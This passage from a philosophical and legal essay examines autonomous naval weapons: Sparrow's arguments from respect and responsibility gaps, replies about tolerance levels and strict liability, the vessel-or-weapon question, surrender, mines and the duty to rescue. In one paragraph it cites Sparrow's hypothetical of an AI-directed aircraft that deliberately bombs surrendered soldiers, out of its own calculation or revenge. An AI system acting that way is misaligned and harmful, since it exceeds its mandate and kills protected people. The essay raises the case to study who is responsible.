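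Jenkins and Purves also suggest that if a force could permissibly send conventional soldiers, but expects autonomous weapons to cause fewer civilian casualties, then using the weapons is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. But Sparrow's argument is about the enemy's combatants. Sparing a ferry's passengers does not change how a navy treats a destroyer's crew, and a strict absolutist would deny that protecting some people can make up for wronging others. However, if the disrespect is a matter of convention and other considerations can outweigh it, saving civilian lives surely could. The suggestion therefore works better against Sparrow's argument from convention than against Asaro's view that no result could justify delegating the decision.

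At sea there may be no civilians to protect. The destroyer was alone, so the navy could not claim that sending a machine had spared any bystanders. It would have to cite the safety of its own submariners instead. That may be reason enough, but it is harder to present to the destroyer's crew as a sign of respect.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"* (2016), rejects the common explanation that some weapons are *mala in se* because no one can use them in accordance with distinction and proportionality. He observes that even antipersonnel mines can be used to defend a marked site that is fenced to keep civilians out. If he is right, showing that an autonomous weapon can be accurate does not settle whether it is an acceptable way to kill. Sparrow still needs the convention to show that it is unacceptable.

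### If people get used to it

Sparrow admits in a note that the convention his argument relies on could disappear. If the campaign for a ban fails, the public may get used to autonomous weapons and lose its revulsion, as it did with artillery and submarines, and his argument would then no longer hold. He is less worried about people growing used to robots in civilian life. He suspects that this would intensify their outrage at robots killing humans, because they would want to maintain the distinction between "us" and "them".

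The history of submarines shows how quickly such attitudes can change. German submarines' attacks on merchant ships without warning helped bring the United States into the First World War. In December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its own submarines to wage unrestricted war on Japanese shipping. A merchant sailor who had a claim not to be attacked kept that claim whatever the public on either side had come to accept. By contrast, if the wrong in killing by robot depends on a shared understanding that it is degrading, the wrong would disappear once people no longer shared that understanding.

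This result is odd but not absurd. Words can stop being insults over time, but the people who heard them earlier were still insulted. In practice, though, a state could escape the objection by ignoring it for long enough. It would have wronged the first crews it killed this way, but not those it killed in the same way thirty years later.

The change may already have happened at sea. Sailors have lived with mines for well over a century and with homing torpedoes since the Second World War, and many probably see an autonomous vehicle as a further development of these weapons. Carpenter's respondents answered a question about robotic weapons in general. Someone who pictured a robot hunting a person through a street might feel differently about a torpedo sinking a warship. Before applying Sparrow's argument to navies, one would want to know what sailors and their families think about weapons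 that attack ships.

### A hull with hundreds aboard

Nagel's principle is about what one person does to another, but attackers at sea seldom single anyone out. The captain of a crewed submarine aims at a ship. He knows that there may be three hundred people aboard but nothing else about them, so it is unclear whether he is aiming the torpedo at them as subjects.

A submarine captain's attack on an enemy warship probably passes Nagel's test, in a general way. The captain attacks because the ship is armed and belongs to the enemy, and the crew can recognise themselves as the object of his hostility because they make her dangerous. He could even say "It's either you or me" with some justice, since they would sink his submarine if they found it. If this is not enough, Nagel's doubt about modern war was justified and most naval combat fails his test.

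Nagel's account is harder to apply to some of the people aboard. He thinks that attackers should spare medical staff, who attend to needs that soldiers share with everyone else, and that it is wrong to attack people who merely feed an army. A destroyer carries cooks and perhaps a doctor, and a torpedo cannot spare them. Nagel distrusts the claim that such deaths are a side effect when the attackers make no attempt to discriminate. If they bomb a village of a hundred people to kill twenty guerrillas, he says, they slaughter the civilians in it. A warship differs from a village because the ship is itself the weapon, and because cooks often fight fires or carry ammunition in battle. The doctor's death remains hard to justify, but it would be equally hard to justify if the captain of a crewed submarine fired the torpedo, so it is no reason to object to autonomous weapons in particular.

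The officer who launched the vehicle could say something similar to the destroyer's crew. She sent it to sink ships like theirs because such ships threaten her own side. Her reason is about them in much the same way as the captain's is, and neither officer has met them or thought about any of them individually. The two attacks therefore differ less because the target is a ship. On land, a soldier may look at the man he is about to shoot, and replacing the soldier with a machine removes that encounter. Replacing a submarine captain who fires at a distant contact removes much less.

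But the captain's reason is based on what he knows now, while the officer's is based on what she knew six days ago. If the destroyer has since lost its guns and its crew are doing nothing but pumping to keep it afloat, the reason the officer would give them is false. The officer's hostility fitted its target when she launched the vehicle, but no longer fits when the torpedo strikes. Nagel's principle therefore supports an objection that does not depend on public opinion and grows stronger the longer the vehicle is out of contact. The objection also applies to anyone who lays a mine and sails away. It doesn't condemn the attack in the original case, because the destroyer could still fight.

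### When nobody is aboard

An attack on an uncrewed craft destroys property and, if nobody else is near, kills no one, so there is no victim to disrespect. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, uses an extreme version of this case to argue that Sparrow's account must be wrong. He imagines that states agree to fight only with autonomous weapons, in a zone without civilians, so that nobody is hurt, and to accept the outcome as if each had sent a champion to a duel. Madock thinks that such a war would plainly be permissible, but that Sparrow's account would forbid it because the machines would still be incapable of showing respect.

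Madock's claim that Sparrow would have to forbid this war is weak. Nagel's principle governs how people treat other people, and Sparrow objects to a way of killing people, so neither gives a reason to object when one machine sinks another. Madock treats a weapon's inability to show respect as a defect wherever the weapon is used, but it matters only when the attacker owes someone respect. His example does count against using the argument from respect to prohibit autonomous weapons regardless of what they attack.

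The sea is one of the few places where something like his war could happen on a small scale, with each side's uncrewed vehicles hunting the other's in deep water. A navy that accepted Sparrow's argument could let its vehicles attack uncrewed craft on their own but require a person's approval before they attacked a crewed ship. It would need a way to tell the two apart, though. It couldn't tell from the sound of a propeller whether anyone was aboard, and an enemy who knew the rule could protect a valuable vessel by putting a single sailor on it.

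The navy could also make an honest mistake. Suppose its vehicle sinks a craft that normally sails empty, on a day when four engineers are aboard to repair the steering. The officer believed she was sending one machine to destroy another, so it would be hard to accuse her of treating the engineers like vermin. Their families could still complain that she had not done enough to find out whether anyone was aboard.

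## Sparrow's earlier argument: who answers for a wrongful attack

The engineers' families would also want to know who was to blame, and the navy might have no good answer. Sparrow argued in 2007, nine years before his article on respect, that the lack of anyone to hold responsible can by itself make a weapon wrong to use. In *Killer robots* he imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have been avenging other robots. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

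His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its designers and the officer who sends it do not control what it chooses to attack, so it is unfair to hold them responsible.
3. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
4. No other candidate is left.
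5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

He gives several reasons for the first step. The rules of war have to apply to somebody, and if prosecutors can never identify a culprit, the rules will not deter anyone. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and the reasons for them. Sparrow also thinks the least we owe an enemy is for someone to accept, or be capable of bearing, responsibility for the decision to kill him. He allows for accidents, and condemns a weapon only if typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

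This argument connects to Sparrow's later one about respect. Sparrow wrote in 2016 that where there is a responsibility gap, a commander who sends the weapon cannot plausibly claim to acknowledge the humanity of the people it kills. To do so, she would have to treat their deaths as something she had decided and must justify. If nobody made the decision, there is nobody whose attitude to the victims could be respectful.

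### A neutral ferry

Suppose a navy sends an armed underwater vehicle to sink enemy landing ships in a strait. Ten days after launch, while out of contact, it torpedoes a neutral ferry and 180 people drown. The ferry's owners had replaced its engines the month before. The vehicle's software, which had kept adjusting itself to the sounds it recorded on patrol, classified the ferry as a landing ship.

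Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, for example by never testing the software on ships with new engines. But if they had warned the navy that the software sometimes confused ferries with landing ships, he thinks the responsibility would pass to whoever used it anyway. And if the software learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

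The officer who launched the vehicle knew that something might go wrong. Sparrow accepts that officers who order artillery fire answer for shells that land off target, and says that armed forces prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. He finds this odd, because advocates praise these weapons for choosing targets well, and that ability is supposed to make them different from weapons that sometimes miss. If the vehicle really chose the ferry, the officer's orders influenced the choice but did not determine it, so punishing her would be unfair.

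The navy could scrap the vehicle, but Sparrow doubts that this would be punishment. He assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that would leave us feeling we had done a serious wrong if the offender turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person. Destroying it would matter as much as a sailor's death, so there would be little point in sending it in a sailor's place.

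The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument, and Sparrow concedes in a note that punishment meant to reform an offender might not require suffering. But retraining the software after the sinking would look more like a repair than a punishment, and the passengers' families would hardly think anyone had answered for the deaths. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

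### How much autonomy the argument needs

The comparison with parents works only if the machine acts on something like its own reasons. In 2007 Sparrow had in mind systems with states resembling beliefs, desires and values, which they could revise through experience. A machine with little or no autonomy is merely a cause, so whoever put it in place is responsible, whereas a full moral agent answers for itself. Sparrow places child soldiers between these extremes because they make real decisions but don't fully understand what they are doing. He expected advanced military robots to fall there too. He thought the cruise missiles and torpedoes of the time raised no new problem.

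In 2016 Sparrow conceded that some weapons have no agency and merely carry out their commanders' intentions. The vehicle in the strait seems to be one of them. It can revise what it counts as the sound of a landing ship, but not the aim of sinking landing ships, which the navy gave it. So on Sparrow's own account, his 2007 argument probably doesn't apply to it.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias defined the "responsibility gap" more broadly, as opening when a system adapts to its surroundings so that nobody can fully predict what it will do. His definition covers the vehicle, but unpredictability is a weaker excuse than agency, because people often answer for risks they chose to take even when they could not have predicted the result.

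*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the middle ground, arguing that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. That seems too strong. A six-year-old who throws a stone at a window has decided to throw it, but we don't hold him fully responsible.

### Knowingly accepting the risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the most direct reply to Sparrow, Simpson and Müller (2016) also start with child soldiers. They agree that some killings leave a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But when the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa abducted children and armed them, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed. An adult who gives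 a learner driver the keys and stays at home is similarly negligent, and the learner's partial competence does not excuse the adult.

MacIntosh (2017) would likewise hold people accountable for using a system to start a harmful sequence of events, whether the system is made up of agents or is merely an instrument. On this view, the officer is to blame for launching a vehicle whose choices she knew she could not predict. This answers Sparrow's complaint about fairness, because the officer controlled the launch.

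But knowingly accepting a risk is wrong only if the risk is unreasonable. Kony's guilt is obvious partly because unjust killing was his purpose, though Simpson and Müller doubt that this distorts the comparison. If the officer sent a poorly tested vehicle into a busy strait, she is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. If thorough tests had shown that the vehicle was safer for shipping than a crewed submarine, launching it may have been reasonable, and she would be hard to blame.

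### Failures that engineers tolerate

Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in the second case, and argue that this is normal for engineered products. They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a product ought to be, which depends on its value, the cost of making it safer, the harm its failure would cause and who would suffer that harm. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if it falls after rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted resources, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

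With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether anyone did wrong. Suppose that the malaria drug mefloquine ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, the drug may still meet that standard. The company is responsible for the hallucinations either way, because it sells a drug that it knows can do harm, and it may owe the patient compensation. But if the drug meets the standard, the company is not to blame.

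For autonomous weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level and test for it, engineers would build weapons that meet it, and commanders would use them only in the conditions it assumes. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the vehicle still sank the ferry, no one would be to blame, which Simpson and Müller call a "blameworthiness gap". The navy would have infringed the passengers' right not to be attacked, but it would not have acted wrongly in taking the risk.

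The same could happen with a crewed submarine. A captain who sank the ferry through an honest and reasonable mistake would probably have committed no war crime. The difference is that an inquiry could ask him what he had heard and why he fired.

People who cross a bridge accept the risk and benefit from the crossing, whereas the ferry's passengers did neither. Simpson and Müller take this seriously, and don't think saving more lives overall is enough to justify the risk. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. The table shows three ways to reduce that number.

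| Policy | Change in risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 19 million people's risk falls to 1 in 19 million; 1 million people's rises to 1 in 100,000 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Unequal reduction | 10 million people's risk falls to zero; the other 10 million's falls to 1 in 1 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first but is objectionable because it makes a million people less safe for the sake of the others. The third makes everyone safer, though some gain more. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the third policy, since the attacker's forces escape the danger and noncombatants on the other side face less of it. They require that the weapons expose noncombatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows.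 They list underwater combat among the settings where this is most obviously feasible.

The first condition may be harder to meet at sea than Simpson and Müller expect. Suppose the strait is so shallow and heavily mined that the navy would never have risked a crew there. Without the autonomous vehicle, the ferry's passengers would have faced no submarine. The vehicle makes them less safe for the benefit of others, as in the second policy, even if it makes fewer errors per attack than a crew would. By Simpson and Müller's standard, the navy should not have sent it, and whoever approved the patrol is to blame.

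### Makers, commanders and compensation

Lucas relies on existing negligence law, which works if an engineer falsified the tests or the officer ignored the tests' limits. But if everyone took proper care, the victims may struggle to get the compensation Lucas thinks they should have.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles. In the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, Asaro says that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that "you don't really have liability in war". The lawsuits over the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down support him. Relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, and in 1992 an American appeals court rejected the claims because the deaths arose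 from combat. In 1996, the US government agreed in a settlement with Iran to compensate the families, without admitting legal liability.

A court can also convict a commander for failing to prevent or punish crimes by her subordinates. *War Torts*, which opens with an autonomous craft that torpedoes a cruise ship, gives three conditions: a subordinate committed a crime, the commander had effective control over the subordinate, and she knew or had reason to know of the danger. If Lucas is right that a machine cannot commit a war crime, the vehicle committed none, so command responsibility does not apply to the officer. After ten days without contact, it would also be hard to show that she had effective control.

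*War Torts* argues instead for strict liability, under which the state would pay even if no one proved fault. *War Torts Autonomous Weapon Systems and Liability* proposes a limited form of strict liability that would also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Strict liability would help the ferry passengers' families and give navies a reason to prevent such errors, but it would not identify a person who had decided that the passengers should die.

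How much that matters depends on why someone objects to the gap. In its 2025 report on autonomous weapons and human rights, Human Rights Watch linked accountability to victims' right to a remedy. A state that investigated the sinking, published the results and paid the families could provide much of that remedy without finding a culprit. Sparrow's demand is harder to meet because he wants a person to answer for the killing.

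### A craft with no captain

By long tradition, a captain answers for everything his ship does, even while he is asleep. Under US Navy regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility is absolute, and he keeps it even when he delegates his authority. In June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan while her captain was asleep in his cabin, and seven of her sailors died. The navy held him responsible as captain and removed him from command. It also charged him with offences including negligent homicide, but later dropped all the charges.

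Separating responsibility from guilt in this way is useful in the ferry case, because someone can then answer for the sinking without having committed a crime. But the tradition is fair to captains partly because they have control. A captain accepts command knowing the terms, trains his crew and tells the watch when to wake him. The vehicle cannot wake the officer who launched it, and by the tenth day she may have moved to another post. Lucas's comparison of a scripted vehicle to a captain reasonably describes what each may do, but a navy can court-martial only the captain for disobeying.

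A navy could put a named officer in command of each vehicle until it returned. She would need the authority to shorten the patrol, change the area, reject the list of targets or refuse to launch, since without it she would be a scapegoat. She would be like a captain who has to make all his decisions before sailing. If the vehicle sank a ferry, she could explain to the families why she had sent it into that strait, and she could lose her command.

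Sparrow asked in 2007 that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill or be capable of bearing it. An officer who volunteers to command an autonomous weapon might meet this condition. She accepts responsibility in advance, so holding her to it is not obviously unfair. Sparrow could reply that if the machine made the decision, the officer has accepted only its consequences. That reply is strong if the machine had reasons of its own, but much weaker if it only misclassified an engine.

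The arrangement would also have to limit each officer to a few vehicles. A captain has one ship and can know it well. An officer answerable for two hundred vehicles could not have studied each patrol area closely enough to explain why a ferry was in it.

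## Vessel or weapon: free passage, surrender and the duty to rescue

Putting a named officer in command of an uncrewed vehicle treats it as a kind of ship. One could also treat it as a torpedo that runs for weeks, and nobody commands a torpedo after launch. Sparrow and Lucas think a good deal depends on which comparison is right. The customs of naval war developed around crewed ships, and it isn't obvious which of them apply to a vehicle with nobody aboard.

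### What is different about war at sea

Sparrow and Lucas identify four features of war at sea. First, the sea endangers everyone on it, in peace as well as war, and a sailor who abandons ship may end up alone in freezing water thousands of miles from land. Second, because of this danger, people go to sea together, and a ship's crew mostly live or die together. Third, warships are easier to tell from civilian ships than fighters are from civilians on land, since there are fewer vessels and modern sensors distinguish them fairly well. Fourth, warships and civilian ships share the same waters, because the ocean has no landmarks to bound a battlefield and countries depend too heavily on sea trade to stop it for a war.

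The dangers of the sea and the life that crews share explain why sailors expect help from anyone able to give it, even an enemy. Sparrow and Lucas compare this expectation to insurance, because everyone at sea is safer if everyone can count on rescue. Elaborate rules let neutral ships keep sailing during other countries' wars because warships and merchant ships use the same waters. Sparrow and Lucas think these customs are what ordinary just war principles require in unusual conditions, not a separate morality of the sea. They think a similar duty to help may exist in deserts and snowfields.

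These customs arose from shared danger at sea, so they fit uncrewed vehicles badly. An uncrewed vehicle has no crew who could drown, so its owner can fight at sea without sharing that danger.

### Ship or torpedo?

By 2016, according to Sparrow and Lucas, lawyers were coming to agree that autonomous craft above a certain size are vessels, while a remotely piloted craft is an extension of the ship that controls it. If an armed vehicle is a vessel, it seems to need the ability to do for itself what the rules require of ships, such as recognising a surrender and helping the shipwrecked. If it is a weapon, the people who use it must make sure that its use complies with the rules.

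Lawyers also disagree about whether such a craft can be a warship. Only warships may exercise a belligerent's rights at sea, which include attacking enemy ships and stopping and capturing merchant ships. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2016) concluded that uncrewed craft were unlikely to qualify, though navies might still lawfully use them.

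*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, the US Naval War College's 2023 restatement of existing law, lets any state designate an uncrewed craft as a warship. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, one of the drafters, defends this in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. He traces the definition of a warship to the Paris Declaration of 1856, which abolished privateering (licensing private owners to attack enemy shipping). Privateers often hired criminals, so he infers that the definition is about discipline and does not require anyone aboard.

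The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) explains that the new edition adds that an officer may command an autonomous vessel whose crew serve on another ship or ashore. That describes a craft with a working communications link quite well. The vehicle that sank the destroyer had been out of contact for six days, so it would be hard to say that people ashore were manning it.

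The older San Remo Manual dates from 1994, and its drafters did not foresee uncrewed warships. A revision began in 2019 but stalled during the pandemic, and some of the experts left to write the Newport Manual because they found the work too slow and the scope for changing the rules too narrow. Heintschel von Heinegg, one of those who left, reports considerable opposition in the San Remo group to counting certain uncrewed craft as warships. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, which is in charge of the revision, resumed work in September 2025 with what its *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute* describes as the first expert meeting of the new phase. The two manuals may therefore give navies different advice on whether such craft are warships.

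The Newport Manual treats the expendable, explosive-laden boats that Russia and Ukraine steer by remote control as weapons rather than warships. This seems right for a boat that destroys itself, while a vehicle that fires a torpedo and returns looks more like a vessel. But a navy could make the same vehicle expendable by ordering it to ram another target once its torpedoes were gone. It would be odd if that order changed the duties owed to the crew of the first ship the vehicle attacked.

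Whether an autonomous vehicle is a vessel or a weapon may matter less than it appears to, because people have the duties either way. A ship's duties, including the duty to rescue, belong to her captain, her crew and the state that sent her, not to the software that steers her. The classification affects when they must fulfil those duties. If the vehicle is a weapon, the officer must satisfy the rules when she launches it, whereas if it is a vessel, its owners must ensure that it complies when it attacks. We can therefore ask of each duty whether an officer could fulfil it days in advance.

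### A torpedo already running

Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo at an enemy frigate eight kilometres away. At forty knots, the torpedo will take about six and a half minutes to arrive. Four minutes into the run, the frigate hoists a white flag. Sparrow and Lucas would call the frigate's destruction a tragedy but not a crime, because the submarine's captain fired at a lawful target. If he had fired after seeing the flag, he would have committed a war crime.

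Many modern torpedoes trail a wire that lets the submarine steer them or shut them down. A captain who sees the flag while the wire is intact and lets the torpedo run on has no excuse. In the original example, he is excused because he can do nothing more and did nothing wrong in getting into that position.

Sparrow and Lucas apply the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon. If the vehicle is a weapon, the officer may launch it as long as she doesn't know that its intended targets have surrendered, even though they might surrender later. If it is a vessel, it must be able to detect a surrender before it fires. But they suspect that the comparison with a torpedo becomes unconvincing once the delay between launch and attack lasts days rather than hours.

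The reason is probably that the officer's excuse depends on how unlikely a surrender is in the meantime. Hardly any ship surrenders in a given six minutes, but over six weeks a whole navy might. The excuse therefore weakens gradually, with no particular hour at which the vehicle stops being like a torpedo. The officer can limit this by planning a short patrol. She can also have the vehicle listen at set times for a recall. Listening needn't give it away, since crewed submarines usually receive messages from headquarters without answering. A recall would deal with an armistice, but it wouldn't help a single ship that raised a white flag.

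Crewed submarines can miss a recall too. On 7 May 1945 the German submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland, although Admiral Karl Dönitz, by then Germany's head of state, had already ordered the submarines to stop fighting. Her captain said the order had not reached him. An officer who has lost contact with an uncrewed vehicle is in much the same position as Dönitz, except that U-2336 had a captain aboard who could have recognised a ship's surrender if he had seen one.

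The legal wording on surrender also leaves a loophole. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) cites the US Navy handbook, under which a warship escapes attack only if she "in good faith unambiguously and effectively conveys a timely offer of surrender". She can do this by hauling down her flag, hoisting a white one or taking to the lifeboats. If the only enemy nearby is a vehicle that detects only propeller noise, its owner could argue that she did not convey her offer to anyone.

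This argument would be hard to accept as a general policy. The law forbids an armed force to order that there be no survivors, or to fight on that basis. A navy that filled a sea with craft unable to accept any surrender would come close to breaking this rule. A torpedo can't accept a surrender either, but the captain who fired it can accept one before firing again.

### Drifting mines and frightened shipowners

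Calling the vehicle a weapon makes questions of surrender easier for the officer, but it makes questions of free passage harder, at least if the weapon it resembles is a mine.

Vessels may use the high seas, which belong to nobody, if they let others do so safely. The international collision rules require a lookout "by sight and hearing", which suggests that the drafters expected a person to be watching. Sparrow and Lucas see no reason why an autonomous craft should fail this requirement if it avoids collisions as well as a crewed vessel does. They expect coastal states to be more suspicious of such craft in their own waters, because a navy may send an uncrewed craft where it would not risk a crewed submarine.

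A 1907 convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the minelayer loses control of them, and lawyers now apply its principles to modern mines. Sparrow and Lucas point out that a particular ship is very unlikely to hit a particular mine, but nobody takes this as a reason to relax the rule. They also report an argument that armed autonomous submersibles are just sophisticated drifting mines, and that the law should therefore prohibit them.

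The San Remo Manual requires drifting mines both to be directed at military objectives and to become harmless within an hour. The vehicle looks for enemy warships, while a contact mine explodes against any hull, but this difference does not remove the time limit. If the vehicle counts as a mine, it was unlawful for nearly all of its six days at sea. If it counts as a torpedo, it only has to sink or become harmless at the end of its run, and its owner decides how long the run lasts.

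The use of CAPTOR, the moored torpedo launcher, has provoked little international protest, which suggests that states are more tolerant than this. Sparrow and Lucas infer that freedom of navigation need not rule out autonomous weapons in open waters, but they give three reasons for caution. CAPTOR stays in one place, so it endangers less of the sea than a vehicle that roams. Its makers advertise it as a weapon against submarines, so people on surface ships may feel they have little to fear from it. And when Sparrow and Lucas wrote, such systems had not killed any noncombatants. They expected opinion to change dramatically the first time an autonomous weapon at sea attacked a merchant ship or, worse, a passenger ship.

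The last reason weakens the argument most. If a weapon has harmed no civilians, silence about it is poor evidence that people would accept such harm. They may not even have known about the weapon.

Sparrow and Lucas add that a very accurate weapon could interfere with free passage by frightening shipowners, even if it never attacked the wrong ship. Suppose a thousand merchant ships pass through a strait each month, and each has a one in a million chance of being attacked by mistake. On average, there would be one mistaken attack about every 83 years. If half the owners still send their ships the long way round, trade suffers a real loss. The right of free passage exists to protect trade, so Sparrow and Lucas think that whether owners are willing to send their ships through may matter more than how safe the ships are.

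This gives a lot of weight to fear, including fear that an enemy has stirred up. Shipowners are also afraid of crewed submarines, which navies are allowed to use. Sparrow and Lucas answer that a reluctance to face autonomous weapons may express the value judgement that only human beings should be responsible for decisions to kill. But the objection then depends less on navigation than on whether that judgement is sound, or at least whether other people must respect it, which leads back to the disagreement between Lucas, Asaro and Sparrow.

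The fear of armed autonomous vehicles matters more if a navy wants to cause it. A government could keep merchant ships out of a strait by announcing that it had released such vehicles there, even if it had released none. The law of blockade, however, requires a navy closing a coast to keep ships out with real forces. Sparrow and Lucas think autonomous craft could only partly enforce a blockade, because it is hard to imagine them capturing ships.

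The law of mines also requires minelayers to record where they put their mines so that someone can clear them after the war. Recording a location makes no sense for a vehicle that moves, but the purpose still applies, and Sparrow and Lucas conclude that autonomous weapons must reliably make themselves harmless on instruction or after a set time. An officer can arrange this before launch. It is probably the easiest of these requirements to write into a treaty, because it doesn't depend on whether the craft is a ship.

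Sparrow and Lucas expected the dispute to end as the one over submarines did, with states permitting the craft because of their military value.

### The *Laconia* and Article 18

In September 1942 a German submarine sank the *Laconia*, a British troopship, in the South Atlantic. The magazine Responsible Statecraft puts the number aboard at about 2,700, including 1,500 Italian prisoners of war. The submarine's captain began to pick up survivors, and other ships set out to help. An American bomber then attacked the submarine during the rescue, killing dozens of survivors and forcing it to dive. Dönitz, who commanded the submarine fleet, responded with what became known as the Laconia Order. It forbade crews to rescue anyone from the ships they sank, right capsized lifeboats or hand over food and water.

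The judges at Nuremberg held that the order broke the London Protocol of 1936, which required an attacker to move a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. But because British and American submarines had behaved in much the same way, the judges did not increase Dönitz's sentence for the breach.

States then wrote a duty of rescue into the Second Geneva Convention of 1949. Under Article 18, the parties to a conflict must take "all possible measures" without delay after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. They must also care for those they collect and search for the dead. Unlike the London Protocol, the convention covers enemy sailors as well as the people aboard merchant ships.

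The duty to rescue depends heavily on the word "possible". The Red Cross commentary of 2017 accepts that a submarine has little room for survivors and relies on staying hidden. It suggests that the submarine could instead leave rafts, food or water, or report the survivors' position after moving away, if it can do so without exposing itself. The US Navy's handbook likewise says that a submarine that cannot safely rescue survivors should report their position at the first opportunity.

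In March 2026 the American submarine USS *Charlotte* torpedoed an Iranian frigate, the IRIS *Dena*, in international waters off Sri Lanka. *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* (Kraska, 2026) states that the *Dena* was only the fourth warship sunk by a submarine since the Second World War. *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (ClickOrlando, 2026) reported at least 87 dead and 32 rescued. Legal experts told ClickOrlando's reporters that it was unclear whether the submarine had done enough for the survivors. Just Security concluded that the Americans had not broken Article 18 even if the *Charlotte* never called for help. The Americans almost certainly knew that the frigate had sent a distress call before she sank and that Sri Lankan rescuers arrived within the hour.

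An uncrewed vehicle could have left the scene with the same result. But Just Security's reasoning depends on the distress call and on how near the frigate was to Sri Lanka. If a ship sinks in mid-ocean before anyone can send a distress call, the attacker may be the only one who knows people are in the water.

### What a craft without a crew owes the shipwrecked

Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, give four grounds for the duty to rescue. Anyone at sea might one day need rescue, while most ships will seldom have to provide it, so the custom benefits everyone and is only a small burden. Families need to know what happened to their relatives, and to bury them if they can. Even people whom nobody reaches in time are better off with some hope of rescue than abandoned. And to rescue an enemy is to recognise that he was an enemy only as a combatant, and is now simply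 a person who needs help.

Uncrewed craft weaken the first of these grounds. A navy supports the custom partly because its own sailors may need it. If it sends mostly machines to fight, it will have few sailors in the water and less to gain from rescuing other people's. Sparrow and colleagues make a similar point about engineers, who have little reason to fear being adrift and in need of rescue themselves. The other grounds are unaffected, because an enemy sailor still needs rescue and still has a family, whatever sank his ship.

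Using uncrewed craft could strengthen or weaken the duty to rescue. A captain is allowed to leave survivors behind if stopping would endanger his crew. An uncrewed craft has no crew to endanger, so Sparrow and Lucas suggest that it may be under a stronger obligation, perhaps even while fighting continues. Yet the law requires only what is possible, and a craft without rafts, a radio beacon or room for passengers can do nothing to help. Sparrow and colleagues warn that when such craft are the only ones close enough to save lives, the duty to take "all possible measures" may require no action at all.

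A navy could then avoid a demanding duty by leaving out rescue equipment. We don't usually accept such excuses. A doctor on call who switches off her phone can't defend herself by saying she never heard it ring. Article 18 addresses the parties to the conflict, so one could argue that a state must consider rescue when ordering craft and planning their patrols. But the law has never required this of weapons. Mines, torpedoes and cruise missiles cannot rescue anyone, many strike aircraft can do very little, and few people consider this a design fault.

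Those who reject a duty to fit rescue equipment also say that uncrewed craft are only tools, and that the duty to rescue belongs to the people who use them. It does, but those people must have some way to fulfil it, and an officer two thousand kilometres away with no other ship in the area has none. When an aircraft sinks a ship, its force can often send a vessel. That suggests a compromise in which a navy may use craft that cannot help survivors, but only where it or someone else could reach them in time. Sparrow and colleagues go further and want states to establish quickly that uncrewed craft should be able to contribute something to rescue. They argue that this becomes more necessary as the craft take on more complex tasks.

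The equipment could be simple. Sparrow and Lucas mention inflatable rafts and beacons that would attract other ships. The main objection is that a beacon gives away the vehicle's position, but its signal could be delayed. Sparrow and colleagues note that navies already have devices that send a short burst of data after the submarine that released them has left. A vehicle travelling at eight knots would be about 44 kilometres away after three hours, and an enemy who knew only the position of the sinking would have about 6,000 square kilometres to search.

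In water at about 5°C, people without protective suits may die within one to three hours, so a beacon delayed by three hours would mainly help those who had reached a raft. A shorter delay would save more people but put the vehicle at greater risk. An officer who sets the delay before launch is deciding how much the machine is worth compared with the survivors. Sparrow and Lucas expect it to be hard to persuade other countries to put the "safety" of a machine ahead of survivors' lives. A navy can reply that its own sailors may depend on the vehicle, which is sometimes true but doesn't justify a blanket rule against helping.

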